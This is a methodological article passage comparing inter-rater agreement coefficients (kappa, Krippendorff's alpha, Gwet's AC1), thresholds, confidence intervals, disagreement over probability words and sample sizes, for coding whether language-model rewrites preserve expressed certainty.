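Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines chance as drawing labels at random from the pool of all the labels the coders used. For two coders and yes-or-no labels, this gives

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n_yes × n_no),

where n is the number of labels (two per text), d is the number of texts on which the coders disagree, and n_yes and n_no count the labels of each kind. For the rare fault, alpha is 1 − (199 × 8) / (12 × 188), or 0.29. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing labels.

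Kappa and alpha diverge when one coder says yes more often than the other. Suppose two coders both say yes to 40 texts and no to 30, and disagree on 30. If the disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.39. If the same coder says yes in all 30, kappa rises to 0.44. Alpha is 0.40 in both cases. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, criticize kappa for this, because a consistent difference between coders is a form of unreliability and should not improve the score. Their objection is sound, though the effect is usually small.

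**Ordinal alpha** is for labels that have an order, such as "no clear difference", "slightly more certain" and "clearly more certain". The versions above are nominal, which means that they treat every disagreement as equally serious. The ordinal version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels:

distance = number of labels from one level to the other, inclusive − half the number at the two end levels.

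If coders used the three levels 60, 30 and 10 times, the distance from "no clear difference" to "slightly" is 90 − 45 = 45. The distance from "slightly" to "clearly" is 20, and the distance across the whole scale is 65. Squaring these gives weights of 2,025, 400 and 4,225. Confusing "no clear difference" with "slightly" then counts about five times as much as confusing "slightly" with "clearly", which a researcher may not want. An interval version of alpha treats all steps as equal.

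Alpha can differ greatly depending on whether the ratings are treated as nominal or ordinal. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five coders rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger's chances, on four levels from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Nominal alpha was 0.48, but ordinal alpha was 0.76 because most disagreements were only one level apart. A reported alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which version was used.

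**AC1** comes from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. It assumes that coders guess only on hard cases and label the rest correctly. On a yes-or-no question, a guess produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are spread, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of yes labels. This gives

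chance agreement = 2p(1 − p).

For the rare fault, the estimated share of guesses is 0.23, chance agreement is 0.11 and AC1 is 0.91. With q categories, chance agreement is the sum of p(1 − p) over all categories, divided by q − 1. AC1's weak point is its estimate of guessing, which is 100% in the balanced set, although an even split may only mean that half the responses are faulty.

**Agreement on positives** ignores the texts that both coders passed:

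agreement on positives = 2a / (2a + d),

where a is the number of texts to which both said yes. For the rare fault it is 4/12, or 0.33. It equals the F1 score of either coder when the other's labels serve as the reference. It makes no correction for chance, but coders who flagged 6% of responses at random would score only about 0.06. Correcting for that gives (0.33 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06) = 0.29, which is kappa. The two match exactly whenever both coders say yes equally often. Agreement on negatives looks much better, at 0.96, but random labelling at these rates would already give 0.94.

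| | Rare fault | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes / both no / split | 2 / 90 / 8 | 46 / 46 / 8 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on positives | 0.33 | 0.92 |

### Is a low kappa misleading when a fault is rare?

Feinstein and Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990. The case against kappa is that it varies with how common a fault is, even when the coders' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two coders each label 95% of faulty responses and 95% of sound ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Their raw agreement is about 0.90 however common the fault is, but kappa is 0.81 if half the responses are faulty and 0.45 if 5% are.

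Gwet attributes kappa's low values to its chance correction, which treats every label as a possible guess even when most texts are easy to label. *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, compares coders to doctors who diagnose textbook cases with little error and guess only on the others. In Gwet's simulations, 95% of cases had the feature and each rater guessed on 5% of cases. On average, kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, and AC1 was less than 1% below it.

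Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from an experiment with people in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. Over 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, so the researchers knew the right answers. They sampled from these judgements to build 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings. They calculated each session's true reliability by subtracting an estimate of lucky agreement from raw agreement, basing that estimate on how often both people gave the same wrong answer. Raw agreement predicted true reliability best and explained 84% of its variation, compared with 72% for AC1 and 31% for kappa and alpha. When the categories were split 99 to 1, true reliability averaged 0.56 and AC1 0.62, but kappa and alpha averaged only 0.04.

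Kappa's defenders reply that the critics are measuring something else. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the rate at which two independent coders would disagree. AC1 therefore rises as labels become more lopsided, even though coders can then agree more easily by habitually choosing the common label. In one of their examples, two raters each put 90% of cases in one category and never agree on a case in the other. That is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, but AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

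The same problem affects the rare-fault example. If each coder had flagged 6 responses at random, AC1 would have been about 0.87, only slightly below the observed 0.91.

Vach and Gerke also object to the simulations in which AC1 comes closest to the "true" reliability, because Gwet defines that reliability using the same model of guessing from which AC1 is derived. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is less circular, but its true reliability still includes every non-chance agreement about the common category. With a 99-to-1 split, a session of 100 items has about one item of the rarer kind, so no statistic could show much about whether people recognised that kind.

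Kappa's defenders can argue that it should be lower when faults are rare, even if the coders are just as skilled. If coders are right 95% of the time and 5% of responses are faulty, a coder correctly flags 4.75 in every 100 responses and wrongly flags another 4.75, so half the flags are false. When half the responses are faulty, only 5% of the flags are false. The labels are therefore much less useful for finding faults when faults are rare, and the lower kappa reflects that.

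In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, but Scott's pi, a close relative of alpha, is slightly negative. One rater put 2 people in the rare category and the other put 5 there, with none in common. Gwet considers the negative value counterintuitive, but a value near zero seems about right if the rare category is the reason for the study.

Evaluators of uncertainty preservation usually want to find the inflated claims rather than confirm that most claims survived, so alpha and agreement on positives are often more informative than AC1. A low alpha does not prove that the coders or the codebook are poor, because the sample may have contained too few faults to tell. The remedy in that case is to code more texts that are likely to contain them.

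### Skewed labels in two studies

Elkins and Chun had coders label 198 responses to ethical dilemmas and published all the main agreement coefficients, so their data show how much the choice of coefficient matters.

| | Position on the action | Consistency of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 5 | 4 |
| Share in the commonest category | 56% | 75% |
| Raw agreement | 0.818 | 0.874 |
| Kappa | 0.700 | 0.699 |
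| Alpha | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| AC1 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

The coders disagreed on about 36 responses when labelling the position and about 25 when labelling the reasoning, but alpha was the same for both. The reasoning labels were more lopsided, so alpha's estimate of chance agreement was higher for them, at about 0.58 instead of 0.40, and this offset their higher raw agreement. AC1's estimate of chance agreement was between 0.14 and 0.15 for both sets of labels, so AC1 was higher for the reasoning labels, as raw agreement was.

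Elkins and Chun argue that AC1 is the more appropriate coefficient here because their labels are skewed. AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often the coders gave the same label overall, but it gives little information about agreement on the rarer labels. Only 12 responses received the final label "uncertain", and the coders could have disagreed about all of them and still reached a raw agreement of 0.818.

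Agreement for each category shows directly where coders agree, and the stance study by Kucuk and colleagues gives enough detail to calculate it. They grouped their seven bands into three tiers: the two most common positions, the three uncertain positions in the middle, and the two extremes. The most common positions made up 86% of the quotations. Alpha for the tiers was 0.35, while a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one over the number of categories was 0.75. The published counts imply that agreement among the three language models acting as coders was 0.90 on the most common positions, 0.45 on the middle ones and 0.32 on the extremes. The models therefore agreed less than half the time on the middle tier, where many hedged passages fall, and a reader could not tell this from the 0.75 alone.

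### Where the usual thresholds come from

Researchers often describe agreement as "moderate" or "substantial", terms from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. On that scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. In the worked example, agreement goes from "fair" to "almost perfect" when the fault becomes common, even though the number of disagreements stays the same.

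The scale is even less meaningful for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked patients' answers to a Norwegian register of tonsil operations, relied on AC1 and raw agreement wherever AC1 and kappa diverged, then graded both coefficients with the same labels. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should use the scale this way. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in children's teeth, handled the problem better by noting that AC1 has no accepted thresholds of its own and reporting both coefficients.

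The other common thresholds come from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis, which recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 and allows tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.67 and 0.80. These thresholds are stricter, but they are also conventions. Nobody has shown that conclusions become sound at 0.80 or unsound at 0.66, and the right minimum depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. Hayes and Krippendorff themselves say that the minimum depends on the research problem, and their software reports results for several possible minimums.

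A fixed threshold also makes sense only if a coefficient means the same thing in every dataset. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, alpha was on average 31 points below true reliability as they defined it, so a cut-off of 0.80 would have rejected many sessions in which people mostly agreed for good reasons. A threshold does less harm as a first filter. For example, *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) used alpha to sort 46 models into tiers, then examined the kinds of errors made in the reliable tier.

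### How precise is an agreement figure?

An agreement coefficient is an estimate from a sample of texts, and another sample would give a different value. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that variation could be. It comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The standard formula for kappa, which Gwet's 2008 paper reproduces, gives these results for the worked example:

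| | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fault | 0.29 | −0.07 to 0.65 |
| Balanced | 0.84 | 0.73 to 0.95 |

The interval for the rare fault runs from no agreement beyond chance to "substantial" agreement. The coders labelled 100 responses, but nearly all the evidence about the fault comes from the 10 that at least one of them flagged. AC1 has a much narrower interval, about 0.85 to 0.97, but it mostly reflects their agreement that sound responses are sound.

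Variance formulas can fail in small samples. In Gwet's simulation with 95% prevalence, the formula for kappa was accurate with 100 cases, but with 20 it gave only about a fifth of the true variance. In *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, Gwet also warns that researchers and software packages routinely calculate confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more coders, with a variance formula that is invalid for that purpose.

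No simple formula gives a confidence interval for alpha, so researchers use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the coded texts, in which a text can appear more than once, and recalculate alpha. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, the interval around 0.76 ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They also calculated the probability that the true alpha fell short of a given minimum, which is more useful than a pass or fail verdict. The probability was 95% for a minimum of 0.80 and about 1% for 0.70.

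The bootstrap can't make up for having few examples of a rare fault either. If both coders flagged only 2 of 100 responses, about 13% of the bootstrap samples will contain neither of those responses. Elkins and Chun's intervals show a milder effect of skew. Alpha was 0.698 for both the position labels and the reasoning labels, but the interval was 0.62 to 0.78 for position and 0.58 to 0.80 for reasoning, where the labels were more skewed. Both intervals include Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.67, so we can't tell from the data whether agreement on either set of labels reaches it.

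The researcher also has to resample the right units. Quotations from the same article tend to resemble each other, so 30 quotations from one article carry less information than 30 from different articles. Kucuk and colleagues therefore resampled whole articles and obtained an interval of 0.74 to 0.79 around their alpha of 0.76. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled pairs of judgements, and their interval may be too narrow because several of those pairs came from the same newspaper article.

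Some studies report instead that agreement is significantly better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff dismiss this test as irrelevant, because agreement can be better than chance when the data are still far too unreliable to use. When Kucuk and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's labels, alpha stayed within about 0.015 of zero, so an alpha of 0.05 would easily have passed the test.

### Agreement at the level of the conclusion

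Evaluators usually want to know how often a model inflates certainty, or whether one model does so more than another. Coders can agree about that while disagreeing about individual texts. In the rare-fault example, both coders would report a fault rate of 6%, even though they mostly flagged different responses. Evaluators might be able to use that rate, but they could not use the flags to choose which responses to send back for correction.

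In Kucuk and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.76 for single quotations, while the three models' scores for whole articles, which averaged about 33 quotations each, correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. These figures are not directly comparable, because a correlation ignores constant differences. On the 100-point scale, Claude's scores were on average 4.6 points lower than GPT-5.1's, and Gemini's were 4.1 points lower. These gaps hardly affect how articles rank, but they do affect estimates of where the average article falls. The ranking is also less certain than 0.96 may suggest, because the rank correlations imply that two models would put a randomly chosen pair of articles in the same order about 88% to 91% of the time.

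The most relevant check is to repeat the final analysis with different coders. In Kucuk and colleagues' main comparison, articles on perception and movement scored an average of 8.8 points higher than articles on higher-level thought. The gap stayed between 8.5 and 9.0 when any one of the three models that coded the articles was left out. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on which of these models did the coding, but it cannot rule out an error that all three share.

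For uncertainty preservation, the equivalent is to calculate each model's inflation rate separately from each coder's labels. Suppose one coder finds that model X inflates 30% of claims and model Y 20%, while a stricter coder finds 40% and 30%. The coders disagree about both rates but agree that the gap is 10 percentage points. A study could then report the gap with some confidence, but not the claim that model X inflates 30% of claims.

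Agreement also has to hold within each group that a study compares. Elkins and Chun checked a simple agree-or-disagree score against their human labels and found a kappa of 0.60 overall. Kappa was 0.90 for the Chinese models and 0.74 for the American commercial ones, but only 0.25 for the small open models, whose stated decisions often contradicted their reasoning. The study made its strongest claims about the small open models, so Elkins and Chun based those claims on the human labels instead.

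## Why do careful readers disagree about how certain a text sounds?

An agreement coefficient measures how much coders disagree but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. A coder who overlooked a "not" should reread the text, but two coders who understand "likely" differently may both be reading correctly. The table compares how well coders agreed on different types of code in four of the studies described earlier.

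| What the coders decided | Type of code | Coders and texts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a conclusion is generalised (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Grammar, such as present tense | Two experts, plus a third coder on 100 texts | kappa 0.79–0.95 |
| Whether a reply contains an apology (Alnasser and colleagues) | Explicit wording | Two experts, 100 replies | kappa 0.91 |
| Which text sounds more certain, after deliberate edits (Belem and colleagues) | Overall impression | Three of the researchers, 150 pairs | kappa 0.68 |
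| Whether a program extracted a cue and its condition correctly (Du and colleagues) | Accuracy check | Two of the researchers, 891 pairs | kappa 0.61 |
| Whether a disputed claim was kept, softened, dropped or replaced (Alnasser and colleagues) | Meaning of the whole reply | Two experts, 100 replies | kappa 0.54 |
| Which text sounds more certain, in ordinary rewrites (Belem and colleagues) | Overall impression | 129 online participants, 240 pairs | alpha about 0.25 |

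Coders generally agree less on codes that depend less on surface form. The best evidence comes from Alnasser and colleagues, because the same two people coded the same replies for both an apology and the outcome of the claim. Kappa was 0.91 for the apology and 0.54 for the claim. Part of that gap comes from the claim's extra categories, since merging "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced" raised its kappa to 0.67.

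Comparisons between the studies are much weaker, because the coders, texts and coefficients all differ. The figure from Du and colleagues does not measure how certain a text sounds. If each reviewer accepted about 82% of the pairs, that figure corresponds to raw agreement of about 88%.

The two figures from Belem and colleagues show how much these other differences matter. Coders in both studies judged how a text sounds, so the type of code cannot explain why agreement was 0.68 among the researchers but 0.25 among the online participants. The researchers had more experience with the task, and the pairs they judged probably contained more obvious differences. Language models had deliberately changed a few words in these pairs, for example by adding "definitely", to raise, lower or preserve the certainty of a scientific finding. The researchers' kappa was about 0.74 where the edits had changed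 the certainty, but only 0.22 where the edits were supposed to preserve it. Some of that drop occurs because kappa tends to be lower when most labels are the same, but it also suggests that people agree about large changes and disagree about whether tiny ones count.

Other certainty studies found intermediate levels of agreement. According to Belem and colleagues, Pei and Jurgens reached an average alpha of 0.57 for ratings of certainty in scientific findings, after several rounds of annotation. In the study by Wuehrl and colleagues, coders' certainty ratings on a four-level scale had an average rank correlation of 0.44.

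### Carelessness and vague rules

Carelessness probably explains little of the low agreement among the online participants. Belem and colleagues recruited 138 people and excluded 9, most for failing an attention check or spending too long off the screen. The rest all had a degree and had matched the majority's answer on at least four of five practice examples. Yet on average, a participant's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the mean ratings of the others. Agreement among the general public may be even lower, because the screening favoured people who read as most others do.

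An evaluator who suspects carelessness can show each coder some of the pairs again a week later. Coders who often contradict their earlier answers are either inattentive or guessing on close cases. If a coder repeats their answers but differs from everyone else, the cause is more likely to be the rules or how that person reads.

Vague instructions probably contributed more. Participants had to say which text presented its main finding more confidently, and they saw two worked examples. But the instructions did not specify how large a difference had to be to count as "slight", so one person may record a change from "shows" to "demonstrates" while another ignores it.

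Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, separate errors between neighbouring levels of a scale from errors of two or more levels. This distinction can help diagnose why coders disagree about certainty. "No clear difference" and "slightly A" are neighbours, so coders who split between them may need more examples near the boundary. Coders who split between "slightly A" and "slightly B" are two levels apart and disagree about the direction of the change, so the definition may need work.

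Xu and colleagues tested the distinction by having two graduate students code four sets of educational texts and then rank the tasks by difficulty. Tasks whose neighbouring categories seemed more blurred produced more errors between those categories. This is only modest support, because the study used two coders and at most 40 texts per task. Better rules also have a limit, because a codebook can specify how to label "suggests" without changing what the word conveys to coders.

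### The same word can mean different odds

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent describes a case from 1951, when he sat on the board that oversaw US intelligence estimates. The board had approved a report saying that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent had meant a 65% chance, but a senior State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had worked on the report together and agreed on its wording, so carelessness is a poor explanation for their disagreement.

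Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials about phrases of this kind. The analysts gave a percentage for each of 41 expressions presented out of context. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the analysts answered within 10 percentage points of the most common answer.

| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Share within 10 points |
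|---|---|---|
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Suggests | 60% | 58% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Indicates that | 70% | 51% |

"Probably" and "likely" easily met this standard, but several hedges common in scientific and medical writing did not. The results partly support a codebook that treats "may", "might" and "could" as equivalent, since the most common answer for all three was 50%. But for "might" and "could", at least a third of the analysts gave an answer more than 10 points away from 50%, so a particular reader might still notice if one of these words replaced another. The survey was informal, and Wark could not rule out that colleagues had compared answers.

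Later research found similar variation in other groups. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 studies in which people assigned numbers to expressions of probability. The average readings of 35 expressions were spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", but for 29 of them the averages differed between studies by more than chance would explain. Individual readings vary more than averages do, and one study they cite found readings of "likely" from 50% to 95%.

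Much of this variation seems to be stable. Vogel and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten showing that individuals are fairly consistent in how they interpret probability words. Dhami and Wallsten later argued that each person has a stable vocabulary of these words. People assign different numbers to the words but often rank them in a similar order.

Other researchers dispute how consistently a person interprets the same word. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that readings can depend heavily on context, including how common the event normally is. A patient might take "likely" to mean a higher chance for a headache than for a seizure.

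If people rank uncertainty words in the same order but attach different probabilities to them, they should agree more about which of two texts sounds more certain than about how certain each one sounds. Suppose one doctor reads "possible" as 30% and "likely" as 60%, while another reads them as 50% and 90%. Both will say that "likely pneumonia" is more certain than "possible pneumonia", but they may still disagree about whether the difference is slight or clear. A shared order also helps little with near-synonyms such as "could" and "might". People sometimes reverse the intended order, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*.

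### Laypeople, scientists and models read generics differently

Grammar can also lead readers to different conclusions. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees read one-sentence research conclusions. The study also collected 50 sets of responses from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each of 18 conclusions had three versions: a generic such as "statins reduce" heart problems, a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants saw one version of each conclusion and used five-point scales to rate how widely it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to engage with it further.

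Overall, participants rated the generics as applying more widely than the past-tense versions (by 0.36 points) or the hedged ones (by 0.30). The groups differed by similar amounts. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generics' breadth 0.32 points lower and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated it 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher.

The groups also responded differently to the same change in wording. The published coefficients imply that psychologists lowered their ratings by roughly 0.7 points when a generic became a past-tense sentence, and laypeople by about a quarter of a point. The two models hardly changed theirs. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" may therefore strike a psychologist as broadening the claim substantially and a layperson as broadening it only slightly.

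These results make the high agreement on generalised conclusions in the first table harder to interpret. Two trained coders can use grammar alone to agree that a sentence about statins is generic, but a cardiologist and a patient may still disagree about how many people it covers. The coding is reliable, but it does not measure how different readers interpret the sentence.

Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized treatment effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that" the treatment is effective, and only 6% chose the bare generic, which ChatGPT-5 chose 52% of the time. Participants' reasons show how one phrase can convey several things. Some thought "might" was too vague to report a result. One worried that "suggests" could imply a small effect or doubtful statistics, and another that "was effective"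 could mean the treatment no longer works. Teigen similarly argues that such phrases carry conversational implications as well as probabilities.

The study shows that education and subject knowledge can affect how people read a sentence even when nobody has misread its words. But the ratings did not measure expressed certainty, since a reader can recognise that a sentence sounds sure and still not believe it.

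### Should coders settle their disagreements?

Researchers can treat disagreement as error and remove it by training the coders or discussing each case until they settle on a label. Peters and Chin-Yee resolved their coders' disagreements through discussion. This is right when the text and the codebook determine the answer. If a coder marked a hedge as lost because they overlooked it in the next sentence, keeping that label would only add noise.

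Settling on a label through discussion is less reliable when coders disagree about how a phrase sounds. Kent's board discussed its report and agreed on "serious possibility", but its members had different odds in mind. Coders who agree on "slightly more certain" after a discussion may likewise still read the text differently.

Training can also make coders less like the people whose reactions the evaluator wants to predict. After the Yugoslavia report, Kent helped draw up a table in which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. Coders could learn such a table, but most readers will not have learned it. EFSA reports that people's interpretations poorly matched a similar table from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and that showing them the table helped only slightly. People tended to read high probabilities as lower than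 intended and low ones as higher. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) also notes that readers often ignore numerical guidelines.

The alternative to a single score is to report the distribution of readers' ratings. The computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, and later Barbara Plank, have argued that disagreement between annotators can be informative and that a single "correct" label may discard that information. Suppose ten clinicians compare a radiology report with two rewrites. All ten find the first rewrite slightly more certain than the report. Five find the second clearly more certain, and five see no difference. On a scale from −2 to 2, both rewrites average 1. The second could be more dangerous, because half of the clinicians might act on a diagnosis that the radiologist had only suggested.

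Keeping the full distribution of coders' answers makes sense when the evaluator wants to know how a text affects its readers and the coders stand by their answers after a second look. This requires more coders than a single label does. If two of five readers think a rewrite sounds more certain than the original, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such readers who would agree runs from about 5% to 85%. Evaluators may therefore want to keep distributions only for the texts where a misunderstanding would do the most harm.

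The two approaches can work together. Xu and colleagues distinguish errors, which arise from invalid reasons such as misunderstanding the instructions, from valid differences in interpretation. Where coders disagree, an evaluator could ask them to explain their labels, correct the labels that rest on a missed word or a broken rule, and keep the rest. It would be best not to show coders each other's answers, so that nobody changes a considered reading just to match the majority.

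### What does averaging buy?

An evaluator who needs one score per text can average several readers' ratings. Suppose each rating consists of a part that readers share and a deviation particular to one reader. A single-reader reliability of 0.25 means that the shared part accounts for a quarter of the variance in the ratings and the deviations for three quarters. Averaging k readers leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the deviations by k, so

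reliability of the average = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75/k).

This is a case of the Spearman-Brown formula. For any single-reader reliability r, the formula is

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

| Readers per text | Reliability of the average, if r = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.80 |
| 27 | 0.90 |

A reliability of 0.80 means that the average ratings from two separate groups of 12 readers should correlate at about 0.80 across texts. The first few readers help most, and raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 takes another 15 readers. In the online study by Belem and colleagues, 129 people rated 20 pairs each, so each of the 240 pairs had about 11 readers. By this formula, the average ratings had a reliability of about 0.78, which makes them much more useful than one might expect from an alpha of 0.25.

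The calculation assumes that readers are interchangeable and that their deviations are independent. Five radiologists from the same department may share local habits, and their average would then predict other radiologists' readings less well than the formula implies. The calculation also treats alpha as the reliability of one reader's numerical score, which is roughly right for the interval version of alpha, but the nominal version could understate that reliability.

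The single-reader figure, r, also depends on the texts. If the kappa of 0.68 for the deliberately edited pairs could stand in for r, two readers would be enough to reach 0.81. An evaluator should therefore estimate r from a pilot that uses the same kinds of texts and readers as the main study.

An average of readers' ratings can be very reliable and still be biased, because averaging removes only the deviations that differ from reader to reader. If everyone mistakes a longer sentence for a more confident one, adding readers will not remove the error. The shared mistake may even raise the reliability, because readers who make it agree with each other.

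An average can also fall between the readings people hold. In Wark's survey, the analysts' answers for "serious possibility" had two peaks, so the mean would poorly describe what the phrase meant to either group. The split would show in a chart of the answers but not in a reliability coefficient.

Averages also depend on who takes part. If 100 laypeople and 100 biomedical researchers rated a set of generic conclusions, each group's average would be very stable, but the two would differ by about half a point if the results of Peters and colleagues hold. Each average would be valid for its own group, so the evaluator should use patients' readings for a summary addressed to patients and clinicians' readings for a handoff note. When both groups will read the text, reporting two averages is better because a pooled average would change with the number of people recruited from each group.

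## How many texts must be coded, and which ones?

Adding coders makes each text's score more reliable, but the results still describe only the texts they coded. An evaluator needs different samples to discover what kinds of certainty change occur, to check that coders agree about them, and to estimate how often they happen. A dozen varied paraphrases may be enough to start a codebook, but a dozen is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If 5 of 12 randomly chosen paraphrases inflate a claim, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 72%.

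### Finding the kinds of behaviour that exist

Qualitative researchers often collect material until they reach saturation, the point at which new material changes the codebook little or not at all. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, measured how soon this happened in 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria about sexual behaviour and research. They coded the interviews six at a time and recorded every new code. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, 80 of them in the first six interviews and 100 in the first twelve. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more.

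*Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) reviewed 23 articles on saturation. Studies with real data typically reached it after 9 to 17 interviews or 4 to 8 focus groups, but most had narrow aims and similar participants, such as patients with the same disease. A project across four countries needed 20 to 40 interviews to find the broad themes the countries shared. In a study of HIV care, 9 interviews produced 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand the issues fully.

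These numbers do not carry over to model outputs. An interview with 16 open questions, like those in Ghana and Nigeria, can touch on dozens of codes, while a one-sentence paraphrase has room for only a few. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of texts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random texts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A sample of 12 texts has a 46% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that affects 5% of texts. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 texts.

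Choosing texts deliberately uncovers rare codes with far fewer texts than random sampling. In *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever (2017) simulated 1,100 populations of sources and found that the number of sources needed depended more on how rare the codes were than on how many there were. With 101 codes that appeared, on average, in fewer than 10% of sources, random sampling generally needed more than 1,000 sources to find them all. About 46 were enough if every source had to add at least one new code. An evaluator of paraphrases rarely knows in advance which texts will add a new code, but can improve the odds by varying the hedges, document types, models and instructions. The resulting sample can't be used to estimate how common each code is, because the evaluator chose the texts for their variety.

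Researchers also need a rule for when to stop coding. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one in which a researcher codes an initial set of interviews, such as 10, and stops once 3 more in a row add nothing new. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), coders stopped revising their categories when a full batch of transcripts led to no additions, mergers or redrawn boundaries. The paper treats this as a rule for finishing the codebook, not as proof that nothing remained to be found. That caution is right, because a behaviour found in 2% of texts has a 36% chance of not appearing in a batch of 50. If the codes are very detailed, new ones may never stop appearing, as *Big Meaning* (2025) warns for AI coding of large text collections.

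Published claims of saturation often come without evidence. Hennink and Kaiser cite a review of interview studies in health journals, which found that none of the studies claiming saturation used their own procedures to support the claim. Publishing the number of new codes in each batch would let readers judge whether saturation was reached.

### Checking that coders agree

In *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015) recommend drawing the texts for an agreement check at random from the study's own material, then adding more random texts until every category appears. They advise against checking a fixed percentage of the texts, because precision depends mainly on how many are checked. A 7% sample of 500 texts is only 35, which may be too few, while a 7% sample of 10,000 is 700, which is probably more than necessary.

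Krippendorff recommends a formula for the number. Suppose two coders want no more than a 5% risk of accepting labels whose true alpha is below a minimum a. If p is the share of labels in the rarest category, they need

codings = 2 × 1.645² × [(1 + a)(3 − a) / (4p(1 − p)(1 − a)) − a].

For four equally common categories, a minimum alpha of 0.80 requires 139 codings and a minimum of 0.667 requires 81, according to *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from the text-coding software maker ATLAS.ti. If the rarest category has only 5% of the labels, the 0.80 minimum requires about 560 codings.

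Adding texts that are likely to contain a rare fault reduces the coding work, but it also changes the measured agreement between coders. In the earlier example, two coders who were each right 95% of the time had a kappa of 0.81 when half the responses were faulty and 0.45 when 5% were. An evaluator who adds such texts should therefore report agreement on the ordinary random texts separately, because that figure is closer to the agreement to expect on the corpus.

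### Estimating a rate

To estimate how often a model inflates certainty, an evaluator needs a random sample of the texts the estimate is supposed to cover. If the texts are independent, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the rate and n is the number of texts. The margins for a rate near 40% are:

| Independent texts | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points |
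| 400 | ±4.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 points |

Halving the margin of error requires coding four times as many texts. The size of the corpus hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 1,000 texts are about as informative for a million reports as for 50,000.

Belem and colleagues used 397 scientific findings, which by this formula gives a margin of error of about 5 points for a distortion rate near 50%. This sample is large enough to show that distortion is common, but not to distinguish two models whose rates differ by a point or two.

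#### Several responses to the same prompt

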